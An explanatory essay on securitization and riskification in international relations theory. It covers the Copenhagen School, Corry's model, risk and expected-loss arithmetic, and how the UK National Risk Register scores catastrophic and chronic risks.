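# Riskification and securitization: two ways of governing catastrophic threats

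## Threats, risks and the theory of securitization

In international relations theory, securitization and riskification are two ways in which governments, and people who want to influence them, present a grave danger and act on it. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to the survival of something valued, so that an audience accepts measures outside the normal rules. Riskifying it means presenting it as a possible future harm and calling for long-term governance of the conditions that make the harm possible. For example, a president who securitizes drought may declare that it threatens the nation's existence and put the army in charge of the reservoirs. A ministry that riskifies drought may assume that it will come sooner or later and spend twenty years changing what farmers plant and how cities store water.

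Securitization is the older idea. Scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, above all Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed it in the 1990s, hence the name Copenhagen School. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Olaf Corry (2012) developed riskification into a theory through an argument about climate change and presented it as an addition to the Copenhagen theory.

### The elements of securitization

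The theory grew out of a dispute about the word "security". Strategists had long used it for a state's capacity to defend itself against attack, but in the 1980s some scholars wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment too. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, based a concept of security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that such a concept covers almost everything people want and so loses its content. He also disputed the assumption, shared by these scholars and traditional strategists, that more security is always better. He argued that the word is tied to a history of war and state defence, and that people who apply it to a new field encourage the same ways of thinking there.

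Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published the standard statement of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They kept the traditional link between security and survival but no longer restricted security to military matters. In their account, claims about survival can arise in the military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. They wanted to explain how an issue in any of these sectors comes to count as a security issue.

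A securitizing actor declares that something, called the referent object, faces an existential threat, meaning a threat to its survival. The actor is usually a minister, a government or another member of an elite, because the claim needs authority behind it. The referent object is most often the state, but it may be an industry, a religious community, a local ecosystem or the planetary climate. The actor asks an audience, which may be the public or a narrower circle of political, economic or military leaders, to accept exceptional measures that break rules the actor would otherwise have to follow. Buzan and his colleagues call this attempt a "securitizing move" and reserve the word "securitization" for a move that the audience accepts.

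The response to terrorism after 11 September 2001 illustrates all the parts of securitization. Western governments called terrorism a threat to the survival of their societies, much of the public and most legislators agreed, and the measures that followed included mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares terrorism with road traffic, which kills many more people each year. Most people accept those deaths as a fact of life, and governments respond with speed limits and vehicle standards. The number of deaths therefore cannot explain why only terrorism became a matter of security.

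### Why the theory speaks of a speech act

The Copenhagen School took the idea of a speech act from the philosopher John Langshaw Austin, who observed that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, marries by saying it. According to Wæver, saying "security" is also an act, by which a representative of the state moves a development into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block it. Analysts who follow him ask who made the claim, on behalf of what, before whom and with what result, and they can do so without first settling how large the danger really is.

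A regime can declare an uprising a threat to the state, but the declaration works only if the police obey and the leaders still believe it. Wæver's main case is communist Eastern Europe, where rulers treated nearly all social contact with the West as a danger to the system and could invoke security against any reform they disliked. This stopped working in 1989. Economic failure had worn down the rulers' own confidence, and when the final crisis came, nobody in the leadership was willing to issue the call to order. Wæver describes this as a failed speech act.

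The example also shows how the theory changed as it matured. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. In the 1998 version, it becomes a security problem only when an audience accepts the declaration. This gives outsiders some power over the outcome, although the audience may be as small as a few generals.

### The price of security language, and the way back

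Security language mobilizes people. Wæver quotes Buzan, who credited the idea of national security with "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". An environmental campaigner who sees a large danger and a slow government has an obvious motive to use such language.

Wæver thought that people who borrow the language of security for other problems underestimate its drawbacks. Once a state may use any means necessary, its leaders ultimately decide what is necessary, and nothing in the procedure stops them from serving themselves. The security label also influences the choice of remedy because it suggests an outside attacker and a central state that organizes the defence. Citizens then look abroad for the culprit and overlook their own part in the problem. The label also favours existing arrangements, since defence means keeping things as they are. Finally, a leader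 who invokes the authority of the state against a threat risks losing some of that authority if the claim fails to convince people.

Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale. At one end are issues that government does not deal with. Politicization brings an issue into ordinary public choice, argument and bargaining, with laws, budgets and opponents. Securitization takes it further, beyond the established rules. Desecuritization moves it from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics. Wæver's example is détente, the relaxation of East–West tension in the 1970s and 1980s. West German governments reassured the Eastern regimes about their borders and their survival, which removed some of the regimes' excuses for repression and allowed a little more debate within their countries. Wæver grants that this policy did not itself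 bring about the upheaval of 1989 and claims only that it softened the regimes beforehand.

The school prefers desecuritization because of these drawbacks. However, E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* notes that Buzan and his colleagues called it preferable "in the abstract", which leaves room for exceptions. Some critics regard climate change as one. In *Emergency Politics*, Rita Floyd draws on moral philosophy to ask when, if ever, a state has a duty to treat a threat as an emergency, a question she says scholars have given little attention.

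### What "risk" means

In everyday speech a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Engineers, insurers and economists use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among other senses, the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation value, which is probability multiplied by severity. If an event has probability *p* and would cause harm *C*, the risk in this last sense is

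*R* = *p* × *C*

and where several outcomes are possible, one adds up the products. Suppose that a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a collapse that would kill 2,000 people. Its risk is two deaths a year. A road junction where two people die every year carries the same risk, and a planner who ranks dangers by this figure alone would treat them as equals, although the dam could destroy a town in one night.

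The formula requires a value for *p*. Insurers can estimate it well for house fires because they have records of many thousands of similar cases. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists among the technical senses of "risk" a decision made when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown, decision theorists speak of uncertainty. A new industrial chemical may be harmless or may poison rivers for a century, and its makers have no record of similar cases from which to estimate the odds. Much of the argument about catastrophe concerns imaginable harms whose probability people can only guess.

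The German sociologist Ulrich Beck built a theory of modern society on that condition. Beck argues that industrial societies were mainly concerned with producing and distributing wealth. They treated accidents and pollution as side effects that experts could calculate and insurers could cover. But industry and technology later produced dangers too large and too strange for those methods, such as radioactive fallout, the hole in the ozone layer and global warming. In *World at Risk*, Beck calls these dangers "manufactured uncertainties" because they come from human decisions and people often cannot see or feel them. A society becomes a risk society when its members know that it produces such dangers and begin to argue about them.

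Beck, in *Living and coping with world risk society*, ascribes three features to such dangers. Their causes and consequences are not confined to one place. Nobody can calculate the consequences, because the science is incomplete and experts disagree about what would be acceptable. Money also cannot compensate for the damage, as it can when a factory burns down. He also argues that anticipating disaster compels people to act, whether or not their world is objectively more dangerous than earlier ones. This argument is close to the Copenhagen School's, though Beck also believes that the dangers exist regardless of what anyone says about them. After 2001 he extended the theory to terrorism, though *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) distinguishes deliberate attacks that exploit a society's vulnerability from ecological and financial dangers, which arise as side effects.

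The claim about insurance has held up less well. Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, point out that private companies do insure against terrorism and other catastrophes. Within about a month of the September 2001 attacks, a committee of the US House of Representatives was discussing how to rebuild the insurance market, and an official of the General Accounting Office later testified that insurers no longer considered terrorism an insurable risk. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government temporarily shared in compensating losses while the industry developed its own products. This history supports Beck more than his critics allow, because the insurers themselves had lobbied for government backing. But it counts against his stronger thesis that control is now only pretence. Officials and companies looked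 for new ways to price, spread and prepare for a danger they could not calculate, and Aradau and van Munster want scholars to study each of these methods.

Two approaches to such dangers, precaution and resilience, recur throughout the literature. Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established its probability or mechanism, as when a government bans a suspect chemical while tests are still running. Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. For example, a city whose hospitals have their own generators can keep treating patients when the grid fails.

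### Catastrophes and military threats

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process that would seriously harm humanity on a global scale. A volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun and ruined harvests on several continents would qualify, even if nearly everyone survived. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is a clear example.

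The second half of that definition is contentious. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 classed an outcome as existential if it would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that somebody has to decide what that potential is. Bostrom later listed failure to reach "technological maturity" among the existential catastrophes. By that standard, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would a humanity wiped out by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and they want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. In the terms of securitization theory, the dispute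 is over whether the referent object is living people, the species, or a future that some people hope for.

Catastrophic threats such as global warming differ in several ways from the military threats around which the language of security developed. An invading army is an enemy with a purpose, and the harm arrives within days. Buzan thought that military threats had ranked first for so long because they come "very swiftly" and provoke outrage at foul play. Nobody intends global warming. Its causes lie in the daily activities of billions of people, much of the damage comes decades after the fuel is burned, and every country is exposed. Wæver gives particular weight to the absence of an enemy. States have practised security as a contest of wills, in which one side tries to force the other to submit, and a warming atmosphere has no will to break or deter. Some catastrophes are closer to the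 military pattern. A pandemic can spread in weeks, and a nuclear war would involve enemies.

### The puzzle of the 2000s

By the early 2000s, officials who had spoken of threats were increasingly speaking of risks, even in fields where there was an enemy. Introducing a collection of studies in *Security, Technologies of Risk, and the Political*, Van Munster, Aradau and Lobo-Guerrero (2008) wrote that "risk is now everywhere", from natural disasters and terrorism to health and finance. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, drawing on Beck, argued that Western governments had given up the ideal of complete security and now managed risks under uncertainty. Didier Bigo had already urged students of securitization to look beyond dramatic declarations to the routines of police, border guards and intelligence services, who try to prevent dangers that have not yet appeared.

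These practices fitted badly into the Copenhagen scheme. For example, a system that scores every airline passenger for the likelihood of being a terrorist does not require anyone to claim that the nation's survival depends on any one flight. It runs every day with no end in sight, and perhaps no public ever accepted it, so it is hard to call securitization in the 1998 sense. But a secret score that passengers cannot contest is hardly ordinary public bargaining either. Some writers concluded that risk was a wider form of securitization that made exceptional measures permanent. Corry observed in 2012 that this large change had barely affected the Copenhagen School's own theory, which still recognized security only where someone claimed an existential threat.

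## How an issue is turned into a risk

The Copenhagen School had worked out what a speaker must claim to make an issue a matter of survival. Corry asked what a speaker must claim to turn an issue into a risk, and what the speaker then calls on people to do. He named this speech act riskification and looked for its "grammar", the rules such claims follow. His answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause.

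### Direct and constitutive causes

Suppose the people of a region live almost entirely on potatoes, and a fungus destroys the crop. The fungus is the direct cause of the famine that follows. Dependence on a single crop is a constitutive cause, which makes the famine possible even though the region may live with it for a century without harm. If the people also grew oats and kept cattle, the fungus would cause hardship but not famine.

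In Corry's theory, the language of threats refers to direct causes of harm, and the language of risks refers to constitutive causes, which he also calls "conditions of possibility". A government that regards the fungus as a threat will inspect ships and burn infected fields. If it regards dependence on potatoes as a risk, it will try to get farmers to plant other crops. Corry calls this a "second-order" kind of security because it acts on the conditions that make a danger harmful. Such a policy doesn't require anyone to know which danger will come, since varied crops also protect the region against drought and pests not yet identified.

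The two kinds of claim differ in where they place the danger. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry's description of securitization as directed against "external and ungovernable threatening others". A government under attack cannot direct the enemy general, so it can only repel or deter him. Dependence on potatoes, by contrast, lies inside the region, and the region's government can influence it through seed prices, land law and advice to farmers. A claim about constitutive causes therefore draws attention to people's own part in a problem, which Wæver thought the security label hides.

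Whether a cause counts as direct or constitutive depends partly on the harm in question. A shortage of hospital beds is a constitutive cause of a deadly epidemic, but it is close to a direct cause of death for a patient who dies waiting for a bed. This is only a minor problem for a theory of speech acts, because analysts using it only need to identify which cause a speaker names and what harm the speaker attributes to it. The model is less useful to planners who want to decide which causes to tackle first.

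### From a possible harm to a lasting programme

Riskification begins when someone names a possible harm, without having to claim that it is imminent or fatal. Morsut and Engen describe it as a harm that may come from several sources, at an uncertain time, and to which no direct response is available. Judge and Maltby (2017), in *European Energy Union?*, draw on Felix Ciută's work on energy security, which distinguishes a logic of war, where failure means extinction, from a logic of subsistence, where it means "dysfunction". A long power cut, for example, would stop trains and force hospitals to cancel operations, but it would not destroy a country.

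The speaker then turns from the harmful event to the conditions behind it. In a city that expects floods, a storm will be the direct cause of the damage, while the constitutive causes include houses on low ground, streets that let no water through and a drainage system with only one pumping station. A flood has too many conditions to list, so in practice speakers pick out those that somebody could change. This choice favours some people over others, because householders may have to move if the city's planners blame the position of the houses, while developers may have to pay if the planners blame the paving.

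Next, an institution has to be able to govern the chosen conditions. Officials map the flood plain, set a standard for new buildings and put an agency in charge. This can be difficult. *Planetary financial policy and the riskification of nature* uses Corry's word more narrowly, for banking supervisors' attempts to treat damage to nature as a source of financial risk, and reports mixed progress. Policymakers found it comparatively easy to treat the transition to a low-carbon economy this way, but they have had growing trouble with environmental exposures unrelated to climate. A bank may well find it easier to estimate how a carbon price would affect a coal company than how the loss of pollinating insects would affect all its borrowers. Some supervisors are now trying tools that examine whether banks could cope with a range of future scenarios, which partly avoids the need to turn every exposure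 into a risk.

Riskification tends to produce what Corry, quoted by Morsut and Engen, calls "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability and boosting governance-capacity". In the flooded city, the authorities reduce vulnerability by moving houses or adding a second pumping station, and they increase their capacity to govern by training inspectors and giving the drainage agency a say in planning decisions. Both kinds of measure change the referent object itself, which sets riskification apart from defence, which Wæver had associated with keeping things as they are.

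Corry also describes the policy behind such programmes as long-term social engineering. Morsut and Engen note that he does not explain the phrase, referring instead to the tradition of risk management. They therefore use a definition from Odeyemi's *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security* (2021): deliberately guiding the public "towards a particular way of thinking and acting" about risks and threats. Under this definition, a flood programme would aim to change what residents expect and how they behave, as well as where they live.

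### Why a risk has no natural end

A government can defeat an army or arrest the members of a terrorist cell, but a risk is a possibility that remains as long as the conditions that create it do. People often want to keep those conditions.

Consider again a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a collapse that would kill 2,000 people, which amounts to a risk of two deaths a year. Engineers reinforce the dam and reduce the yearly chance of collapse to 1 in 10,000. The town below installs sirens and practises evacuation, so that a collapse would kill 200 people. The risk is now

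*R* = 1/10,000 × 200 = 0.02 deaths a year,

a hundredth of what it was. But it is still above zero, and only emptying the reservoir would bring it there. The town would then lose its water and electricity.

Time matters too. If the chance of collapse in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one collapse in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Over a century, the risk is almost 10 per cent for the original dam and about 1 per cent for the reinforced one. The safety programme has to last as long as the dam, because the lower figure holds only if somebody keeps repairing the concrete, and the sirens need continued testing if they are to save lives.

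Corry's model does not require such figures, and speakers can riskify a danger whose probability nobody knows. The dam example still shows why the model replaces emergency measures with permanent ones. An emergency measure interrupts normal life, and those who propose it usually promise a return to normal. Dam inspections have no such end point because they are part of normal life with a dam.

### Three grammars compared

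Corry compares the modes by three criteria. The grammar is what a speaker has to claim. The political imperative is what people must do if they accept the claim. The performative effects are what the framing brings about when it succeeds, above all the kind of measure it makes legitimate. The table applies these criteria to securitization, riskification and politicization. The entries for securitization and riskification, and the politicization entry on trade-offs, follow Corry as Morsut and Engen report him. The other two politicization entries follow Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's account of ordinary politics.

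| | Grammar | Political imperative | Performative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Securitization** | An existential threat, which is a direct cause of harm, faces a valued referent object | Defend the referent object against the threat | Exceptional measures become legitimate |
| **Riskification** | Certain conditions, which are constitutive causes, make harm to a governable object possible | Make the object more resilient and easier to govern | Precautionary measures become legitimate |
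| **Politicization** | The issue is a matter of public choice | Argue, bargain and decide | Trade-offs with other goods become legitimate |

The table's entry on trade-offs concerns whether a government can weigh protection against other uses of public money. A transport minister can say openly that another set of crash barriers would save two lives a year but that the money would do more good in hospitals. Voters may disagree, but the argument is respectable. A minister who has just declared that the nation's survival is at stake can hardly say that survival would cost too much. Precaution falls somewhere in between. It supports spending public money against a serious possible harm before anyone can calculate what the protection is worth, but it does not remove the need for a budget. A flood programme may therefore start as precaution and still face the same yearly bargaining as schools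 and roads. Judge and Maltby treat securitization and riskification as ideal types, simplified models that help researchers compare cases, and the table is best read that way.

### An engineered pandemic in each grammar

Much depends on the choice of grammar. Suppose scientists warn a government that someone could build a highly contagious virus in a laboratory and release it on purpose.

A president may securitize the danger of a biological attack by announcing on television that a hostile group is preparing a virus that could destroy the nation. If her audience accepts the claim, the president, the intelligence services and the army gain power. Police search laboratories without a warrant, the government closes the borders, and editors of scientific journals have to withhold papers. These measures are supposed to end when the group has been caught, but the president decides when the danger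 has passed, and she can always point to possible imitators.

The health minister may riskify it instead. Without naming a suspect, she says that laboratory equipment is becoming cheaper, many laboratories can order genetic material by post, and hospitals have few spare beds, so a release by anyone could end in disaster. Her claim strengthens public health agencies, laboratory inspectors and the bodies that set technical standards. Companies that sell synthetic DNA must check each order against a list of dangerous pathogens, cities test their sewage for new viruses, and a factory reserves some capacity for making vaccines. The agencies revise these rules every few years but set no end date, because the knowledge of how to build viruses will remain.

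An opposition politician may prefer to politicize the matter by asking how much the country should spend on protection against pandemics when the same money would pay for cancer treatment, and how much delay biologists should have to accept. The decision then falls to parliament and, at the next election, to the voters. The result is an ordinary law or a line in the budget, which lasts until a majority votes to end it.

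The same measure can appear in all three versions. A president may impose checks on DNA orders by decree, an agency may adopt them as a permanent standard, or parliament may pass them after an argument about cost. To tell which grammar was at work, an observer has to look at how supporters justified the measure. Morsut and Engen class even the COVID-19 lockdowns as riskification on this basis. The DNA example also involves a human enemy, unlike climate change, for which Corry developed his theory, but a government can still riskify a danger that an attacker might cause.

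### Why Corry wanted a third category

Writers who regarded risk as a wider, permanent form of securitization had in effect stretched the idea to cover risk. Corry called a change of this kind "potentially problematic and momentous", but he did not think that the Copenhagen School should absorb it by loosening its central term. His reason resembles Wæver's complaint about the word "security". If securitization covers both a declaration that the nation will perish unless it acts immediately and a twenty-year plan to improve drainage, saying that someone has securitized an issue conveys very little information.

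Treating riskification as a separate category keeps the term "securitization" precise and, in Corry's view, lets scholars recognize a kind of security politics that they would otherwise miss or misdescribe. He argued that it also helps them study ordinary politics. If the only categories are emergency and normal, "normal" can mean anything that is not an emergency. Once risk has its own category, scholars have to say what ordinary politics consists of, and Corry suggested that it treats an issue as one good to be weighed among others. He tried out the model on studies that had concluded that climate change had been securitized.

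Research on European gas supplies shows why riskification is a useful category alongside securitization. After interruptions to gas imports and worsening relations with Russia, the European Commission warned increasingly insistently that supplies were insecure. Researchers disagreed about whether it had securitized energy policy. They also found a paradox, since the same fears supported both arguments for a common energy policy and member states' arguments for keeping control of their own. Judge and Maltby argued that resolving the paradox requires agreement on whether energy supply is a security concern and on what kind of concern it is. They compared Britain and Poland and found that both governments had moved gas up the security agenda, but the British government treated it as a risk and the Polish government as a threat. They traced the difference to how energy is governed, through the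 market in Britain and through the state in Poland, and doubted that the Commission could build closer integration on fears that differ so much. A researcher looking only for securitization would have found it in Poland but might have overlooked the change in Britain.

The comparison also shows limits of the model. Judge and Maltby stress that the effect of a claim about security depends on its setting. A country's fuel mix, pipelines and power stations take a great deal of time and money to change, however its government describes the danger. Judge and Maltby also think Corry repeats a fault of the Copenhagen School by treating risk as a single logic with fixed rules, although people in different countries and periods have understood risk differently and argued over its meaning. It is unclear from the model whether a risk can intensify into a threat, or a threat subside into a risk. For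 example, a government that has spent years reducing its dependence on imported gas may declare an emergency when the supplier cuts off supply. Odeyemi, who extends Corry's framework to debates in the United Nations Security Council, lists two common criticisms, that the two logics overlap and that presenting climate change as a risk may be counterproductive.

Corry wrote that risk politics has "its own advantages and dangers". The advantage he names is long-term precautionary governance. His model also suggests why this might be easier to sustain than an emergency. A riskifying claim needs no enemy and no suspension of the rules, so a programme can continue after public alarm has faded. The same features probably create the dangers. Almost any habit can help make some harm possible, and a programme to change it need never end. By contrast, a leader who wants emergency powers has to persuade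 an audience that there is an emergency, and the audience can later notice that it is over.

### Who turns an issue into a risk?

The word predates Corry's work. Morsut and Engen trace it to a 2002 article by C. Heller on the French and global debate over genetically modified crops. As its title indicates, the article contrasts scientific risk with the *savoir-faire*, or practical know-how, of peasant farmers. They report that Heller's riskifying actors are people who "talk" about risks as the most suitable frame for a discussion, and they count this among the few attempts to say who does the riskifying.

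Corry does not identify these actors, which is the largest gap Morsut and Engen find in his model. Students of securitization can ask who spoke, on behalf of what and before whom. Corry describes what a riskifying speaker says, but not who is in a position to say it. Morsut and Engen assume that the speakers work within government strategies and institutions, draw up the plans that make a referent object more resilient, and have enough power to make precaution legitimate. This is a much narrower group than Heller's. An insurer that raises premiums on the coast and a campaigner who publishes a map of toxic sites both talk about risk, but neither can set up a permanent programme. By analogy with the Copenhagen terms, one might say they make a riskifying move that someone in office still has to accept.

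The role of the audience is also unsettled. Morsut and Engen write that an audience accepts precautionary measures after the authorities have explained them. This fits a public campaign for flood insurance better than the secret scoring of airline passengers, which officials neither explained nor asked anyone to accept. If acceptance is a condition, many of the practices that first drew scholars to risk are not riskification. Without this condition, the theory would have no clear way to tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

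The later doctoral thesis *European Union Energy Policy in the 21st Century* argues that the actor was the European Commission, which has consistently presented dependence on imported energy as a risk to the security of supply since the early 2000s. It attributes the Union's present way of governing energy to this successful riskification. Judge and Maltby reached a less favourable verdict after studying national governments, two of which had incompatible ideas of the danger. The two studies agree more on the importance of knowing who is speaking. Judge and Maltby observe that the Commission often used its warnings to propose further integration of national energy policies. A body that stands to gain responsibilities from a risk has a reason to warn of it, whether or not the risk is real.

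### Risk as a social construction and as a fact

Researchers disagree about what a risk is. Corry belongs to a constructivist tradition, whose members ask how people come to understand something as a risk and why they give that label to some dangers and not to others. Morsut and Engen compare his model with risk governance, a field in which researchers advise governments and companies on how to assess risks and decide what to do about them. These researchers generally hold that risks exist whatever people think of them and that better methods can measure them more accurately. Not all of them rely on the product of probability and harm. The risk scientist Terje Aven, for example, defines risk as an uncertain consequence for something people value, and regards probability as only one tool for describing the uncertainty.

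Risk governance also addresses who should take part, a question Corry leaves open. The sociologist Ortwin Renn bases his answer on the kind of difficulty a risk presents. If a risk is simple, with a clear cause and little uncertainty, experts can look for the cheapest remedy. A complex risk has causes that are hard to disentangle, so more kinds of expert have to work on it. When uncertainty is serious, experts no longer know enough and members of the public begin to doubt them, so the people affected should join the discussion. Some risks are also ambiguous, because people interpret the same evidence differently or disagree about what is worth protecting. The wider public should then have a voice, through parliamentary proceedings, consultations or consensus conferences, where groups of people discuss a technical question and try to reach a common view.

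Morsut and Engen argue that the two approaches overlap wherever uncertainty and ambiguity are high. Both then recommend precaution, preparation for possible futures and lasting measures to reduce vulnerability. Once people have agreed through discussion that something is a risk, officials still need to decide how to classify it and what to do about it, and risk governance offers procedures for that. Morsut and Engen do not test this theoretical argument on a case. They also blur a distinction that Corry makes. They equate the deliberation that risk governance calls for with the effects in his scheme, but they count legitimizing trade-offs among those effects, while Corry assigns it to ordinary politics. A consensus conference that weighs a pesticide's benefits against its dangers would then be both riskification and politicization. If such cases are common, the two categories more often describe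 aspects of a single process than alternatives.

A division of labour between the approaches is easier to defend. Engineers can measure how often a river floods while a political scientist studies why the city began to measure floods and not heatwaves, without either having to refute the other. Morsut and Engen want risk governance to supply descriptions of risks and arguments for particular strategies, and the study of riskification to examine the power relations around them. They concede that procedures meant to build trust between experts and citizens can hide conflicts of interest and discipline the public. In a dispute over genetically modified crops, someone trained in risk governance might check whether farmers were included in the discussions and whether the experts had shared their data. A student of riskification would also ask who had decided that the dispute was about risk, even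 though some of the farmers may have come to talk about their livelihoods.

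## The tools of risk government: registers, precaution and resilience

Once a government accepts that something is a risk, its officials list it in a register alongside other risks, decide whether to act before the science is settled, and strengthen the systems that would have to cope with it. These methods developed in response to floods, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks. Each is harder to apply, for a different reason, to a danger that could kill a large part of humanity.

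### From a scenario to a place on the chart

A national risk register is a government's public list of the emergencies it thinks the country should prepare for. Britain's is the public version of a classified assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. According to the accompanying introduction, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it covers 95 risks, including pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and a national power cut.

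Each entry begins with a specific scenario, because a pandemic could be mild or devastating and a single score for "pandemic" would not be useful. Officials describe a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. Without a common rule, assessors might compare the best case of one danger with the worst case of another, according to a methodology document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In the 2026 pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill.

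Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. This is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because attackers can change their plans quickly. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that departments use data and models to estimate the likelihood of storms and accidents. For terrorism and sabotage, they weigh attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, and also express the result as a percentage.

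The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services such as water and transport. Officials score each kind separately and combine the results into a single number from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood bands, which are the same in both editions, and two of the impact scales from the 2025 edition. Likelihood and impact are scored separately, so a scenario can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, or the reverse.

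| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact bands have probably not changed since. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions, which matches the third row.

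Officials plot the two scores on a chart called the risk matrix so that planners can compare very different emergencies. The pandemic scenario has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. In the 2025 edition, officials protected sensitive information by merging some related risks into a single point at the average of their scores. This averaging can hide an exceptionally destructive attack among milder ones.

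Finally, every risk has an owner. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says that the department that deals with a subject day to day also assesses its risks and makes sure that plans exist. Panels of outside experts review the assessments. Ownership matters for riskification because, in Corry's model, somebody has to be able to govern the conditions behind a harm. But it does not guarantee that the plans will work. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) examined preparations for solar storms, which can disrupt power grids and satellites. The auditors found that central government did not fully understand how different sectors planned to respond, and that officials had done little to test the plans in simulations.

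The scores can change a lot. Officials put the loss of drinking water in the lowest impact band on the 2025 chart. In 2026 they moved it to the highest, because further analysis had shown much larger effects on hospitals, schools and other services. Britain's dependence on piped water had hardly changed in those eighteen months. If assessors can misjudge such a familiar danger by four bands, their scores for unprecedented events deserve much less confidence.

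### What the highest and lowest bands hide

The top band for deaths begins at 1,001 and has no upper limit, so a scenario that killed 10,000 people would get the same score as one that killed everybody. Expected loss, the product of probability and harm, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that one scenario has a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people and another has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth:

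0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

The second figure is 8,000 times the first. Yet both scenarios would score 5 for impact, and the second would score lower for likelihood. A planner who used only the chart would prioritise the wrong one. Counting only British deaths would reduce the second figure to 6,900, which is 0.01 per cent of the roughly 69 million people extinction would kill in Britain, but it would still be larger than the first.

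The lowest likelihood band is also open-ended. It includes both a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction and a 1 in a billion chance, though the expected loss is 8 million deaths in the first case and eight in the second.

The short time horizon also makes rare dangers look small. An event with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in any one year has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening at least once in five years, which gives it a likelihood score of 2. If the same event were malicious, officials would assess it over two years, get just under 0.2 per cent and score it 1. Over a century, the chance reaches about 9.5 per cent if the yearly chance stays the same. The chance of more familiar dangers also rises over longer periods. The 2026 register gives the pandemic scenario a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. Even if that chance stayed at 5 per cent in every five-year period, the chance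 of at least one such pandemic in a century would be about 64 per cent.

Officials can reasonably reply that they use the register to find the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of electricity, and not to rank dangers by expected loss. They then build capabilities that would help whatever the cause. Splitting the top band at a million deaths would probably not change what a local emergency planner does. But a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic needs to know whether the harm would be a thousand deaths or a billion. The register was designed for the planner, and the ministry can learn very little from it. The rule about reasonable worst cases makes this worse because it excludes highly unlikely extremes, which include many global catastrophes.

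Calculating the expected loss does not resolve the problem either, because human extinction has no precedent from which to estimate the 0.01 per cent probability in the example. If the true probability is ten times higher or lower, so is the expected loss.

### Slow dangers and distant ones

Climate change has no entry of its own in the British register, which covers "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that call for an emergency response. The government defines "chronic" risks as long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. The register last included these in 2020, and the government now covers them in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The 26 chronic risks include climate change, biodiversity loss, antibiotic resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence.

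Officials do not place these risks on the matrix because they found probability scores less useful for problems that last for decades and affect many systems at once. They reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might worsen one another. The document also recommends an exercise in which an organization traces the consequences of a scenario over twenty years or more.

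Many chronic risks are constitutive causes in Corry's sense. Antibiotic resistance, for example, means that more people die of secondary infections in a pandemic. The analysis gives examples of what governments do or have done to mitigate chronic risks, but states that these may not represent current policy, even though riskification would be expected to concentrate on such risks. The chronic and acute lists are linked in one way, because owners of acute risks must now show how chronic risks affect those acute risks.

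The division leaves a gap for slow processes that end in a sudden change. A member of parliament asked how the Cabinet Office had considered climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. In *Climate Change*, the minister, Jarvis (2025), replied that the register concentrates on distinct events likely to occur in the next two to five years, and that officials consider longer trends for their influence on those events. A tipping point that the world might cross in 2040 would therefore not qualify. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* partly closes this gap. Participants rate the risk for the next five years, and a "future lens" shows how it may develop over thirty.

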